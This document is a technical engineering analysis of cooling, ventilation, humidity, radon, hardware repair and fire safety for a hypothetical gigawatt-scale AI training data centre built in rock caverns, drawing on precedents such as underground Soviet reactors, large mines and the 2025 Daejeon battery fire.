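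The river's flow matters more than the size of the intake. One gigawatt warms a river of 100 m³/s by 2.4 °C once the water has mixed, however much of the river passes through the site. If regulators allowed the mixed river to warm by no more than 3 °C, it would need to carry at least 80 m³/s for 1 GW, 24 m³/s for 300 MW and 8 m³/s for 100 MW, even in the driest weeks of the year. Many rivers could take 100 MW under that limit, but a gigawatt would need a major river.

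An artificial lake can replace a river, but it takes up a lot of land. The power station Ekibastuz SDPP-1 in Kazakhstan circulates 80 to 120 m³/s of water through a cooling reservoir of 19.6 km², according to *Mathematical Modelling of Thermal Process to Aquatic Environment with Different Hydrometeorological Conditions*. At the same ratio of lake area to flow, the gigawatt load would need a lake of 4 to 6 km², at least ten times the footprint of the optimistic cavern layout.

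### Cooling towers and dry coolers

A cooling tower needs far less water than a river outlet because it evaporates some of the water. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules, nearly 60 times as much heat as warming it by 10 °C. If evaporation carried away the full gigawatt, the towers would lose about 410 kg of water a second, or 35,500 m³ a day. At 300 MW and 100 MW, the losses would be about 10,700 and 3,600 m³ a day. Real towers lose somewhat less because some of the heat warms the air instead.

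Evaporation leaves salts behind, so operators have to drain some of the water and replace it. If they let the salts concentrate fivefold, the gigawatt load needs about 44,000 m³ of water a day, or half a cubic metre a second. A modest river or a large set of wells could supply that. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) reports that sites of several hundred megawatts can use millions of gallons a day, often from drinking-water supplies. The calculated evaporative loss at 300 MW is about 2.8 million US gallons a day.

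Three standard caverns could store enough water to cool the gigawatt load for a week if the supply were damaged. Storing enough for 90 days would take nearly 4 million m³, about twice the combined volume of the 19 caverns that hold the computers in the optimistic layout.

Cooling towers take up little land. A single large natural-draught tower, the tall concrete kind beside many nuclear power stations, can dispose of more than 2 GW of heat. Lower towers with fans would cover perhaps 2 to 4 hectares for the gigawatt load. A tower can cool water only to within a few degrees of the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that evaporation can reach. The wet-bulb temperature rises with humidity as well as air temperature, because water evaporates more slowly into damp air. Even in the tropics it is rarely much above 30 °C, so towers can supply 45 °C coolant almost anywhere.

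Dry coolers lose no water. They work like a car radiator, with fans that blow outdoor air across finned tubes. Air holds so little heat that cooling the gigawatt load would take nearly 60,000 m³ of air a second if the air warmed by 15 °C. The fans would draw roughly 10 to 15 MW, and the coolers might cover 5 to 10 hectares, including the space needed to keep them from drawing in each other's hot exhaust.

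Burying the dry coolers would be impractical. With air moving at 10 m/s, they would need a shaft about 86 m across to bring it down and another at least as wide to let it out.

Coolant temperature matters so much for dry cooling because the coolant has to be warmer than the air, even on the hottest day. Ren and colleagues present simulations of a well-designed liquid-cooled site in Virginia and in Texas, using dry cooling without water spray. The site's annual PUE is under 1.05, but its PUE often rises above 1.15 in the hottest hours. These hot periods can last 5 to 12 hours a day for several months, too long for batteries alone to cover the extra power demand.

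The peak PUE determines how many computers the site's power supply can run. Ren and colleagues cite a technology company's estimate that evaporation would lower it from 1.35 to 1.10 in Central Europe, compared with dry coolers that need chillers on hot days. With a 1.2 GW supply, that would raise the available IT power from about 890 MW to about 1,090 MW. Ren and colleagues suggest dry cooling, with some evaporation of stored water at peak times. This seems sensible for a cavern too, and the water tanks could also go underground.

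A training site could also slow down in hot weather. The engineers at Mayak did this with reactor A, running it at 170 to 190 MW in winter but only 140 to 150 MW in summer, when the lake water was warmer. A single training run of about 100 days could fit in the cool half of the year. An owner who wanted to use the chips all year would lose some computing every summer or pay for a bigger cooling plant.

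The table compares ways to remove the gigawatt of heat at a 10 °C rise in water temperature. The land areas for towers and dry coolers are rough estimates.

| Outlet | Flow | Surface land | What limits it | Water lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River or sea | 24 m³/s of water | intake and outfall only | permitted warming; low river flow | very little on site |
| Cooling lake | 24 m³/s of water, reused | 4–6 km² | summer lake temperature | heavy evaporation |
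| Cooling towers | about 0.5 m³/s of fresh water | 2–4 hectares | wet-bulb temperature | about 35,500 m³ a day |
| Dry coolers | about 58,000 m³/s of air | 5–10 hectares | air temperature | none |

A river or sea outlet is clearly the best of these options for an owner worried about attack. The pumps and exchangers can all go inside the rock, and an underwater concrete intake is a difficult target for a drone. Rows of fans and tubes are easy to damage, although an attacker would have to hit many of them to stop the site. Towers and dry coolers also show up in satellite images. A river outlet hides the machinery but leaves a patch of warm water, as the Soviet Union's underground reactors did.

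### The reactors inside the mountain

The strongest precedent is a plutonium plant at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, formerly code-named Krasnoyarsk-26. Between 1958 and 1964 the Soviet Union started three reactors there, in tunnels under a mountain beside the Yenisei river, to protect them from an American nuclear attack. Rosatom's *Plant inside the Mountain* (2020) quotes the original planners, who wanted 200 to 230 m of rock above the tallest underground buildings. They chose the site partly because the Yenisei had enough water.

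Diakov gives each of the three reactors a design power of 1,450 MW of heat, later raised to 2,000 MW. At the higher power, they could together produce 6 GW of heat inside the mountain, about five times what the gigawatt load and its cooling equipment would release. AD, the first reactor, ran from August 1958 to June 1992, and ADE-1 ran from July 1961 to September 1992. The third, ADE-2, ran until April 2010. World Nuclear News' *Russia starts decommissioning plutonium-producing reactor* gives its start date as December 1963 and Rosatom gives 1964, so the January 1961 date in Diakov's table is probably a mistake.

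*Making the Russian Bomb* (Cochran, Norris and Bukharin, 1995) reports that the AD and ADE-1 reactors sent river water straight through their cores and back to the Yenisei. ADE-2 kept its core water in a closed loop and passed the heat to a second loop, much as a data centre would. It also supplied the plant and the nearby closed city of about 90,000 people with 150 to 200 MW of electricity and about 400 MW of heat. District heating could similarly take some of a data centre's heat, but it would take little in summer, and water at 55 °C is too cool for many older networks unless heat pumps raise its temperature.

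AD and ADE-1 are a better precedent for the amount of heat than for the amount of water. Diakov gives no cooling flow for these reactors, but if they warmed the river water by about 75 °C, as the smaller reactor at Mayak seems to have done, each would have needed only 6 or 7 m³/s at 2,000 MW. Computers cannot run anywhere near that hot, so the gigawatt load would need nearly twice the two reactors' combined flow to remove a quarter as much heat, and Dinorwig is the better precedent for that flow.

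The Yenisei is an unusually good outlet for heat. It carries roughly 3,000 m³/s past the site, so even 6 GW would warm it by only about half a degree once the water had mixed, though that would happen over a long distance. Cochran and colleagues describe surveys that traced radioactivity from the site's discharge for as much as 250 km, mainly along the right bank. A data centre's discharge would not be radioactive, but its heat would also stay near one bank at first.

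Cochran and colleagues report that Landsat satellite images from 1989 show two warm streams entering the Yenisei, one from the two once-through reactors and one from ADE-2. Those reactors released several times as much heat as a gigawatt data centre would, but satellites have improved a great deal since. A deep outfall with good mixing would make the stream fainter, but anyone hoping to hide a gigawatt site would still have to take seriously the chance that a satellite would detect it.

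Chooz A, a commercial power station in the French Ardennes, was closer to a gigawatt in size. The World Nuclear Association lists it at 1,040 MW of heat and 320 MW of electricity. Its reactor, pumps, heat exchangers and cooling circuits stood in two caves in a hillside beside the Meuse, according to *Chooz A*, an account of its dismantling. The station supplied the grid from April 1967 to October 1991.

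For 24 years, a cavern produced about as much heat as the gigawatt load would. Removing that heat was easier than it would be for the data centre, because it left as steam for a turbine hall outside. Steam carries so much energy per kilogram that roughly half a tonne a second would have been enough, compared with the data centre's 24 tonnes of water a second. About 720 MW then remained as waste heat, which went into the Meuse. If the river water warmed by 10 °C in the condensers, they would have needed about 17 m³/s of it, between the flows for the 300 MW and gigawatt loads.

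The Meuse is much smaller than the Yenisei, and it sometimes runs low. In August 2020 the French utility EDF had to stop both reactors at Chooz B, the newer station nearby, because the river had too little water, even though their cooling towers need far less than a once-through system. A training run could pause and resume after a drought like that, but it might lose several weeks.

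## How much air would it need, and can the air be kept dry?

Cooling a gigawatt of computers with air alone would take about 14 times as much air as planners expected to need for a huge new level of El Teniente, a copper mine in Chile. With liquid cooling, the site would need outside air mainly to supply its staff and keep radon down, and about 50 m³ a second would probably be enough. Drying that much air is easy, but keeping groundwater and damp rock away from the electronics takes more work.

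### Cooling with air alone

Warming a cubic metre of air by 1 °C takes about 1,200 joules, compared with 4.2 million for a cubic metre of water. By the same heat formula as before, removing 1 GW with air that warms by 15 °C takes about 55,000 m³/s. *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024) puts the temperature rise across a server at 10 to more than 40 °F (about 6 to more than 22 °C). Even a 22 °C rise would require about 38,000 m³/s.

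The power the fans need is:

fan power = pressure × flow ÷ efficiency

The table assumes a pressure of 2 kPa, fans that are 70% efficient and air moving at 10 m/s. The tunnel area is for the intake only, and the exhaust needs the same area.

| IT power | Airflow | Intake tunnel area | Fan power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 5,500 m³/s | 550 m² | 16 MW |
| 300 MW | 16,500 m³/s | 1,650 m² | 47 MW |
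| 1 GW | 55,000 m³/s | 5,500 m² | 160 MW |

The new level at El Teniente was to produce at least 137,000 tonnes of ore a day and use about 4,000 m³/s of air. *Theoretical determination of the number of adits and cross-sectional area* (Acuña and Soto, 2014) describes a plan to bring the air in through eight tunnels, or adits, each 7 m wide and 7 m high. Even the 100 MW load would need more than 4,000 m³/s. The gigawatt load would need about 110 adits of that size for intake and another 110 for exhaust. At the plan's estimate of $24.5 million for each 2.2 km adit, all 220 or so would cost about $5.4 billion.

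Acuña and Soto's method also provides a check on the assumed pressure:

pressure = friction factor × length × perimeter × flow² ÷ area³

One of the planned adits has a friction factor of 0.0093 kg/m³, a length of 2,200 m, a perimeter of 24 m and an area of 44.6 m². Moving 500 m³/s of air through it requires a pressure of about 1.4 kPa, and adding an exhaust adit of the same size would double that requirement. The table's 2 kPa is enough for caverns up to about 1.6 km from the surface, but too low for deeper ones. Since pressure rises with the square of the flow, doubling the flow through the same tunnel requires eight times the fan power.

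Wider tunnels reduce the pressure but cost more to excavate. For a flow of 3,500 m³/s, Acuña and Soto found that three adits of 11 × 11 m would cost $214 million over 50 years, including electricity, while seven of 7 × 7 m would cost $259 million. The ground at El Teniente limited the adits to 9 × 9 m.

Freeport's Grasberg Block Cave in Indonesia, another of the largest underground mines, needs four main fans of 3,750 kW each, according to *Excavating an Underground Primary Fan Chamber* (2013). Their combined 15 MW is less than a tenth of the fan power the gigawatt load would need. Melo's *Ventilation Planning at the P.T. Freeport Indonesia GBC Mine* describes seven air tunnels, each 2.6 km long, and an eighth beside the ore conveyor. For the neighbouring Kucing Liar deposit, *Kucing-Liar (KL) Mine LOM Preliminary Feasibility Ventilation Design* calls for two more 5 MW fans, four more tunnels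 and eight shafts 6 m across, a large amount of construction to add only 10 MW of fan power.

### The heat that liquid cooling leaves

At the gigawatt load, GB200 racks would still release about 129 MW of heat into the air. Removing that heat by blowing outside air through the halls would take about 7,100 m³/s, nearly twice the flow planned at El Teniente. Even the 100 MW load would need about 710 m³/s.

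Water can take up this heat too. The operator can put coils of water-filled pipe close to the racks and use fans to blow the warm air across them and back to the servers. The fans must still move 7,100 m³/s, but only a few metres within the halls instead of through kilometres of tunnel. If this takes a pressure of 200 Pa, a tenth of the earlier figure, the fans together use about 2 MW. Partitions that stop the cool air in front of the racks from mixing with the hot air behind them would reduce the flow needed, because hotter air carries more heat to the coils.

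The next generation of hardware removes most of this heat at the source. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says the company's Rubin systems have no fans and can run in air as warm as on a summer day. People working in the halls would still want cooler air, and the electrical equipment would still warm its own rooms.

The electrical rooms would need their own reliable cooling. *Diagnóstico y proyección del sistema de ventilación principal de Mina Chuquicamata Subterránea* (Hidalgo Castillo, 2024) found that many faults in the main ventilation system at Chile's Chuquicamata underground mine came from its electrical circuits or from the cooling of the room that housed them. A data centre would have far more electrical equipment, so it should have spare cooling coils and fans in these rooms.

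### Why people have to be there

Clusters newer than the one that trained Llama 3 still fail often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 accelerators. It averaged 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, which is about 40% below the rate in the Llama 3 run if each server holds eight accelerators. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The accelerators' memory was the largest single cause, at 23%, while the cooling system caused only two of nearly 700.

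At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues estimate an interruption every 18 minutes, so failures may increase faster than the number of chips. In ordinary training, every chip waits while the run restarts, which takes up to 10 minutes at that size. The run would then make progress only 44% of the time. Meta's engineers raised this to 80% by dividing the chips into groups and restarting only the group with the fault.

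Software can handle many failures before anyone touches the hardware. Operators keep spare servers ready to replace failed ones, and a restart clears some faults. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and could resolve 73% in a separate study of 256 accelerators. The ByteDance figure is probably the better guide for a frontier run because it comes from large production jobs.

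The broken hardware still accumulates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed at 2–5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. A GB200 rack has 18 computing trays with four accelerators each, so the gigawatt load has about 119,000 trays. If IBM's rate applies to trays, between 80 and 200 would fail every day in the gigawatt load, and 8 to 20 in the 100 MW load.

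Network links also fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a figure from Alibaba that 0.057% of links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month. With one link for each accelerator, the gigawatt load would have about nine failures a day. Technicians would have to fix many of these by hand.

Newer chips may not be more reliable individually. According to the figures in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, an H100 runs less than a third as long between memory errors as its predecessor, the A100. But a site may need fewer of the newer chips. Supermicro fits 1,152 Vera Rubin accelerators into 5 MW. At that ratio, a gigawatt would support about 230,000, roughly half the number in the reference load.

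An owner could try to avoid repairs by sealing the halls for the whole run, as Microsoft sealed its Natick pod. Teague and colleagues cite two explanations for the pod's low failure rate: it held dry nitrogen, without the oxygen and moisture that corrode electronics, and nobody was inside to knock a cable loose. At IBM's failure rates, 6–15% of the hardware would fail in 90 days, which at the gigawatt load is 29,000 to 72,000 accelerators. Nitrogen might lower that number a great deal, but it would not prevent faults in optical connections, and anyone who went in without breathing apparatus would suffocate. Supplying air to technicians is much cheaper than buying tens of thousands of spare accelerators.

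If two technicians need an hour to replace each tray, 200 replacements a day would take 50 technicians working eight hours each. The site would also need electricians, pipefitters, guards and others, but 500 people underground at once would be a generous allowance. At 0.1 m³/s each, about three times the minimum at some large mines, they would need 50 m³/s of fresh air. A 7 × 7 m access tunnel could carry that at a little over 1 m/s, so the site might not need a separate intake tunnel for everyday ventilation. Extracting smoke during a fire could require a much greater flow.

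### Air for engines

Backup generators inside the rock would need far more air than the staff would. To produce 1 GW at 40% efficiency, diesel generators burn fuel at a rate of 2.5 GW, or about 58 kg a second. If each kilogram of fuel needs 25 kg of air, they take in about 1,200 m³/s of air. They would need about 360 m³/s to produce 300 MW and about 120 m³/s to produce 100 MW. Backing up the cooling plant as well would add 20–40% to these flows.

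Three adits like those planned at El Teniente could supply the air for 1 GW. The exhaust is harder to deal with. Mines commonly dilute diesel fumes with about 0.06 to 0.08 m³/s of fresh air per kilowatt of engine power. A gigawatt of engines would need 60,000 to 80,000 m³/s, more air than it takes to cool the computers, so the exhaust would have to leave through sealed ducts. The engines would also release roughly a fifth of the fuel's energy, or 500 MW, through their cooling jackets, so the site would need more cooling water.

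Leaving the accelerators without backup power avoids nearly all of this. The four 3 MW generators suggested earlier for pumps, lighting and other essential equipment would take in only about 15 m³/s of air. They could stand near the portal with a short exhaust duct, though that would make them easier to attack.

Mines need so much air in large part because of their vehicles. Freeport-McMoRan runs about 1,200 diesel vehicles in its underground mines in Indonesia. Its *Diesel Reduction Program Helping to Clear the Air at PTFI* (2026) reports that filters and cleaner engines have halved the soot in the air there since 2019. The company considers battery vehicles impractical in its mines because of the fire risk. An operating data centre needs only a few vehicles to move racks and supplies, but during excavation its builders would need enough air to clear the fumes from diesel machinery and blasting.

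### Damp air and wet rock

Electronics tolerate a fairly wide range of humidity. The 2021 guidelines from the engineering society ASHRAE, as Van Geet and Sickinger summarise them, recommend air at 18–27 °C with a relative humidity of 8–70%, or no more than 50% if tests in the hall show too much corrosion. Manufacturers of equipment in the strictest of the four main classes test that it works at 15–32 °C and up to 80% humidity, but they don't test whether it stays reliable in those conditions.

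Relative humidity is the moisture in the air as a percentage of the most it could hold at its current temperature, so it changes whenever the air warms or cools. The dew point, the temperature at which moisture starts to condense, stays the same unless water enters or leaves the air. Air with a dew point of 15 °C has a relative humidity of 48% at 27 °C but 83% at 18 °C. ENERGY STAR's *Make Humidification Adjustments* therefore advises operators to control the dew point, and gives an upper limit of 59 °F (15 °C) from an older ASHRAE range.

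On a humid summer day, outside air might be at 30 °C and 80% relative humidity, with a dew point of about 26 °C. If it entered the site untreated, water would condense on every surface below 26 °C, including rock at 12 °C and pipes filled with river water. The site can prevent most of this condensation by drying the air at the intake, where a dehumidifier chills it until the excess water condenses and drains away.

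The staff need 50 m³ of air a second, which weighs about 60 kg and carries about 22 g of water per kilogram. Lowering the dew point to 15 °C leaves 11 g per kilogram, so the dehumidifier has to remove about 0.65 kg of water a second, or 57 tonnes a day. Condensing a kilogram of water releases about 2.45 million joules, so removing the moisture takes about 1.6 MW of cooling. Chilling the air itself from 30 to 15 °C takes another 0.9 MW. With chillers as efficient as those assumed earlier, drying and chilling the air needs about 0.7 MW of electricity, or less than 0.1% of the gigawatt load.

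A site cooled only by air would need 55,000 m³/s of it, and drying that much air would take about 1.8 GW of cooling just to remove the moisture. In a humid climate, an air-cooled cavern would therefore have to let in damp air or use a great deal of power to dry it.

Winter air is rarely too dry. Air saturated at −10 °C has about 10% relative humidity after it warms to 22 °C, which is just above the lower limit.

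Even at a dew point of 15 °C, moisture in the air would condense on rock at 12 °C, or on pipes carrying 8 °C fjord water like Lefdal's. The builder can insulate those pipes and keep the hall air away from the bare rock. The main coolant pipes, at 45 °C or more, would stay dry. The coils that cool the hall air would also stay dry if their water were at 18 °C, but they would cool the air less than they would with colder water.

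Groundwater enters through joints in the rock, and the amount varies enormously from site to site. *Development and construction update of the Grasberg block cave mine* (Brannon, Firdausi and colleagues, 2016) describes a drainage system that can pump 1,600 litres a second. Grasberg is near the extreme, because it is in very wet mountains and block caving deliberately breaks up the rock above the mine. The builder of a data centre would choose less permeable rock and inject cement grout into the joints before excavating.

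Norwegian builders have often aimed to limit water leakage in undersea road tunnels to about 300 litres a minute per kilometre. If each 200 m cavern has another 200 m of tunnel and both leak at that rate, the 19 caverns of the optimistic gigawatt layout would take in about 38 litres a second, and the 63 of the larger layout about 126. A cavern has more rock surface than a road tunnel of the same length, so the real figures could be several times higher. Pumping would still take little power, since lifting 126 litres a second by 100 m needs only about 0.15 MW.

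Water that stays on the walls may be a bigger problem than water that drains away. The 19 caverns have about 350,000 m² of rock surface. If a tenth of that were wet and had warmed to 20 °C, perhaps 50 g of water an hour would evaporate from each wet square metre. This would add about 0.5 kg of water a second to the air, nearly as much as the intake dehumidifier removes on the humid summer day.

The usual remedy is to drain the water behind a waterproof lining. For expensive hardware, it would be better to construct a complete building inside each cavern, with a gap around it where water can run down to a drain and staff can look for leaks. The cavern would have to be wide and tall enough to fit both the building and the gap.

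The operator can also keep the halls at a slightly higher pressure than the gap, so that any leaks carry clean, dry air out rather than damp air in. A difference of 10 Pa, about a ten-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, drives air through small openings at roughly 4 m/s. The 50 m³/s of fresh air could maintain that pressure if the openings totalled no more than about 20 m², or 1 m² per cavern in the 19-cavern layout. That would be hard to achieve in a building with large doors and hundreds of cables and pipes passing through its walls. Airlocks and seals would help, and the operator could add more dried air if necessary.

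### Corrosion, dust and radon

Moisture is most harmful when it combines with polluting gases. According to ASHRAE Journal's *Achieving High Reliability, Energy Efficiency in Data Center Design, Operations* (2021), a two-year research project on that combination led ASHRAE to revise its humidity limits for equipment. Operators can leave small pieces of copper and silver in the halls for a month, twice a year, and measure how much they corrode. Underground, likely sources of these gases include diesel exhaust, blasting fumes and some metal ores that contain sulphur. A former metal mine could therefore need gas filters and tighter humidity limits where a new cavern in clean granite would not.

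Dust comes from bare rock, concrete and vehicles. Hidalgo Castillo lists dust build-up among the problems at Chuquicamata. Dust can clog the fins of the cooling coils, and dust on the end of an optical fibre can interrupt the training run. Filters at the intake, sealed concrete floors and a cleaning room for incoming equipment would deal with most of it. The risk is much greater if the owner starts training in the first halls while crews are still blasting the next ones. The two areas would then need separate air supplies and a wall between them.

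Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock containing traces of uranium, is dangerous to staff but not to computers. Its decay products can lodge in the lungs and cause cancer. At Olympic Dam, an Australian mine that produces uranium, copper and gold, the company had bored 13 ventilation shafts by 1992 to remove radon, diesel fumes and heat (*Water Control in Exhaust Ventilation Raises and Associated Fan Works* (1992)). A data centre's builder would avoid uranium ore, but ordinary granite also releases some radon.

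The amount of fresh air needed to dilute the radon depends on the area of exposed rock. If each square metre releases 0.02 becquerels of radon a second, roughly the average for soil, the 19 caverns would release about 7,000 becquerels a second. (One becquerel is one radioactive decay a second.) Fresh air at 50 m³/s would dilute that to about 140 becquerels per cubic metre, below the European Union's workplace reference level of 300. The 63 caverns would reach about 460 with the same airflow, and would need about 77 m³/s to meet the reference level. Solid rock often releases less radon than soil, but fractured or uranium-rich rock can release much more, and groundwater can bring in dissolved radon. Linings and pressurised halls would keep much of the gas away from the staff, but crews working in the gap would still breathe it.

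### What grows with power and what grows with space

Groundwater and radon increase with the size of the caverns, so their ranges in the table run from the optimistic cavern layout to the larger one. Heat, engine air and the number of broken trays increase with the power of the computers.

| Quantity | 100 MW | 300 MW | 1 GW | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from GB200 racks to hall air | 13 MW | 39 MW | 129 MW | power |
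| Air for diesel generators, if underground | 120 m³/s | 360 m³/s | 1,200 m³/s | power |
| Failed computing trays a day | 8–20 | 24–60 | 80–200 | power |
| Groundwater to pump out | 4–14 litres/s | 12–38 litres/s | 38–126 litres/s | cavern size |
| Fresh air to keep radon at 300 Bq/m³ | 2–9 m³/s | 7–23 m³/s | 23–77 m³/s | cavern size |

The amount of fresh air needed for staff depends mostly on the number of repairs, which in turn depends on power. The more fresh air is brought in, whether for staff or for another need, the more work it takes to cool it and remove its summer moisture.

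Fully liquid-cooled racks would nearly eliminate the heat in the first row but would not reduce the damp from wet rock. A compact layout would reduce the damp and the radon, though not the heat. This affects the choice between a new cavern and an old mine, because a disused mine may have several times more space than the computers need, and every open room adds rock surface that can leak water and radon. Walling off unused rooms would reduce pumping and ventilation considerably, provided the water behind the walls can still drain.

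## Can people and equipment be protected from fire?

People and equipment can be protected from fire if the builder keeps most of the fuel out of the underground space and divides the site into compartments, so that a fire in one doesn't shut down the others. Fire limits the size of each compartment much more than the size of the whole site. People are harder to protect than computers because smoke spreads through the tunnels they need for escape.

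### What burns

Racks are mostly metal, but their circuit boards, connectors and cable insulation contain plastic. If plastic makes up 5% of a 1.4-tonne rack, each rack holds about 70 kg of it. If that burned over half an hour, it would release heat at a little over 1 MW. The smoke is more dangerous than the heat. If a tenth of the plastic turned to soot, burning 8 kg would cut visibility to about 10 m throughout one storey of a standard cavern (4,000 m² of floor, 5.7 m high).

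Conventional transformers contain mineral oil for cooling and insulation. A 340 MVA unit like those at Dinorwig might hold 70 tonnes. In a 50 m² pit, this would burn at roughly 90 MW for ten hours. *Fire Protection for Underground Research Facilities* (Priest, 2015) treats burning pools of oil as the most demanding fires for a proposed underground particle accelerator, where the largest single tank would have held only 100 gallons (about 380 litres).

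Lithium-ion batteries can start a fire by themselves. A damaged or overheated cell can enter thermal runaway, in which chemical reactions inside it produce heat faster than the heat can escape. The cell then overheats its neighbours and gives off toxic, flammable gas. Batteries able to run the gigawatt load and its cooling for five minutes would store about 100 MWh.

### Smoke with nowhere to go

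Smoke and heat from a fire in a cavern stay under the roof or move along the tunnels, whereas in a surface building smoke can leave through windows or the roof, and firefighters can approach from several sides. Priest presents modelling at CERN in which a 5 MW fire in a tunnel raised the average gas temperature to almost 300 °C. The gas had cooled to just over 50 °C after 200 m, but visibility in the smoke was almost zero.

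The only way in and out of the Srisailam hydropower station in southern India was a tunnel reportedly 2 km long. Seventeen people were inside when a control panel caught fire in August 2020, and nine of them died. Power Magazine's *Nine Dead in Hydropower Plant Blaze in India* reports that, according to the plant's chairman, the ventilation stopped and the emergency exit would not open when the power went off. Rescuers could not get in until the following afternoon. The Hans India's *Srisailam fire mishap* reports that battery replacement may have caused the short circuit. These are early accounts, and SANDRP (2020), a group that monitors dams in South Asia, complained that there was no credible independent report on any fire at an Indian hydropower project.

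A fire in a large open mine can also last for months. In December 1991, a fire started in Americold's 100-acre cold store in a limestone mine near Kansas City. It flared and smouldered for four months and sent smoke through miles of passages, according to The Seattle Times' *Tainted Food Used After Fire* (1993).

### The battery fire at Daejeon

The best recent evidence on batteries comes from a surface building, the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon, where a lithium-ion battery caught fire on the fifth floor on 26 September 2025. Workers were moving the batteries to a basement room to separate them from the servers. State auditors later found that the workers had not fully cut the power to the battery racks or properly insulated the cable ends, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026).

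According to Batteries News, thick smoke filled the room 30 seconds after the second spark, and within three minutes of the first spark the smoke was too black to see through. The fire destroyed all 384 battery packs in the room. Air in the server rooms reached 160 °C, and firefighters took about 22 hours to put the fire out.

The delay was partly because the centre's staff asked firefighters to avoid using water. The firefighters relied mainly on carbon dioxide and other gases instead, and the flames came back. The local fire chief said that lithium-ion batteries need large amounts of water or have to be submerged, according to Batteries News. Firefighters later kept the batteries in a water tank for two to three days in case they reignited, Asia Business Daily reported.

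The fire burned out only one computer hall, but all 709 government systems at the site stopped. A timeline in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), shows that staff cut power to the burning hall nearly three hours after the fire began and shut down every system overnight. Systems on the lower floors began to restart after two days, once cooling there was restored. A neighbouring hall on the fifth floor had to be cleaned of soot and got power back only after 15 days. Full recovery took 95 days.

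A training run would probably lose less time than that. Its owner could restore a checkpoint onto undamaged racks, whereas the government had to rebuild hundreds of different systems, many of which had no working duplicate elsewhere. The 15 days in the neighbouring hall are a better guide. But smoke would be harder to clear from a cavern, and in Daejeon 63 emergency vehicles could drive up to the building.

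Secrecy was also a problem. Five months before the fire, an official at the centre refused a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The owner of a hidden cavern would have much stronger reasons to keep inspectors out.

### How 86 people got out of a salt mine

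The U.S. Department of Energy's *Salt Haul Truck Fire at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014) presents an official board's investigation of a fire in a New Mexico salt mine, about 655 m deep, that is used as a nuclear waste repository. On 5 February 2014, diesel or hydraulic fluid ignited on hot parts of a truck. Neither the driver's extinguisher nor the truck's fire suppression system put the fire out. The driver had to start the suppression system by hand because managers had disabled its automatic trigger.

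All 86 people underground escaped, but the single hoist had to make three trips, and the last group surfaced about 49 minutes after the fire began. Thirteen people needed treatment for smoke inhalation or other effects. Some had not heard the evacuation announcement. Others struggled to open or put on their emergency breathing equipment, and dirt or smoke hid the reflectors marking the way out.

Thirteen minutes into the fire, the shift manager ordered a ventilation change, expecting it to reduce the smoke, but it sent smoke into areas where the workers expected clean air. A data centre's operator should therefore decide the fan settings for each possible fire location in advance. The mine's rescue team reached the truck more than seven and a half hours after the fire began, so automatic equipment would have to control a cavern fire for a long time without help.

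### What the codes require

NFPA 520, the National Fire Protection Association's *Standard on Subterranean Spaces* (2026), is the American standard for developed caverns and mines. It deals with long escape distances, disorientation, poor ventilation and difficult communication. It does not cover working mines, so a site where excavation continued beside finished halls would probably have to follow two sets of rules. According to Priest, it applies to spaces with a horizontal entrance, not to those reached only by hoist or lift.

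Kansas City, Missouri's code for such spaces, *Underground Space*, allows a limestone mine to have unlimited area but limits each building inside it. A business or industrial building of the most fire-resistant construction can have an area of up to 13,935 m², or three times that with sprinklers throughout. A standard four-storey cavern has 16,000 m², so it would need sprinklers or a dividing wall.

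Nobody in a building may be more than 61 m from an exit, or 122 m if it has sprinklers. An exit can be a fire-resistant door into another compartment. In a cavern 200 m long with an exit at each end, someone in the middle would walk 100 m, plus any detour around the racks. That is acceptable with sprinklers. Without them, the builder would need another exit partway along, perhaps a passage through the 25 m pillar into the next cavern.

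If the outside is more than 1,067 m from a building's exit, Kansas City's code requires a refuge with four-hour fire-resistant walls and 0.93 m² of floor per person, or about 465 m² for 500 people. The space matters because in a CERN simulation, up to 64 people had to wait outside a safe zone while others crowded in at 3.5 people per square metre, more than three times the density the code allows.

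Two other American standards apply to the equipment. NFPA 75 covers rooms full of computers and requires fire-resistant walls, smoke detection and a way to cut the power. NFPA 855 covers large batteries. According to Exponent (2026), its 2026 edition now requires a formal hazard analysis for most installations and adds tests in which laboratories set fire to whole units. Washington State's battery rules apply to lithium-ion systems above 20 kWh (Washington Administrative Code's *Electrical energy storage systems*), and the 100 MWh supply described above would be 5,000 times that size.

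South Korea tightened its rules after the Daejeon fire. Since February 2026, government data centres have had to put fire-resistant walls between batteries and computers and keep power cables out of battery rooms.

### Holding the smoke back

Hot smoke rises to the roof of a tunnel and spreads in both directions, even against a weak draught. Fans can stop it from moving upstream if they blow fast enough, which leaves clean air on that side for people escaping and firefighters entering. The airflow is the air speed multiplied by the tunnel's cross-sectional area, so 3 m/s in a 50 m² tunnel requires 150 m³/s.

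The speed itself depends on the fire. A standard formula for a level tunnel is:

critical speed = 0.61 × ∛(gravity × tunnel height × heat ÷ (air density × specific heat × tunnel area × smoke temperature))

The heat includes only what the smoke carries, and the temperature is in kelvin. Smoke temperature depends on the airflow, so engineers guess an air speed and repeat the calculation until the result stops changing. The table gives results for a tunnel 7 m high with a cross-section of 50 m².

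| Heat carried by the smoke | Critical speed | Airflow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW (several racks) | about 1.5 m/s | about 75 m³/s |
| 50 MW | about 2.8 m/s | about 140 m³/s |
| 100 MW | about 3.1 m/s | about 155 m³/s |

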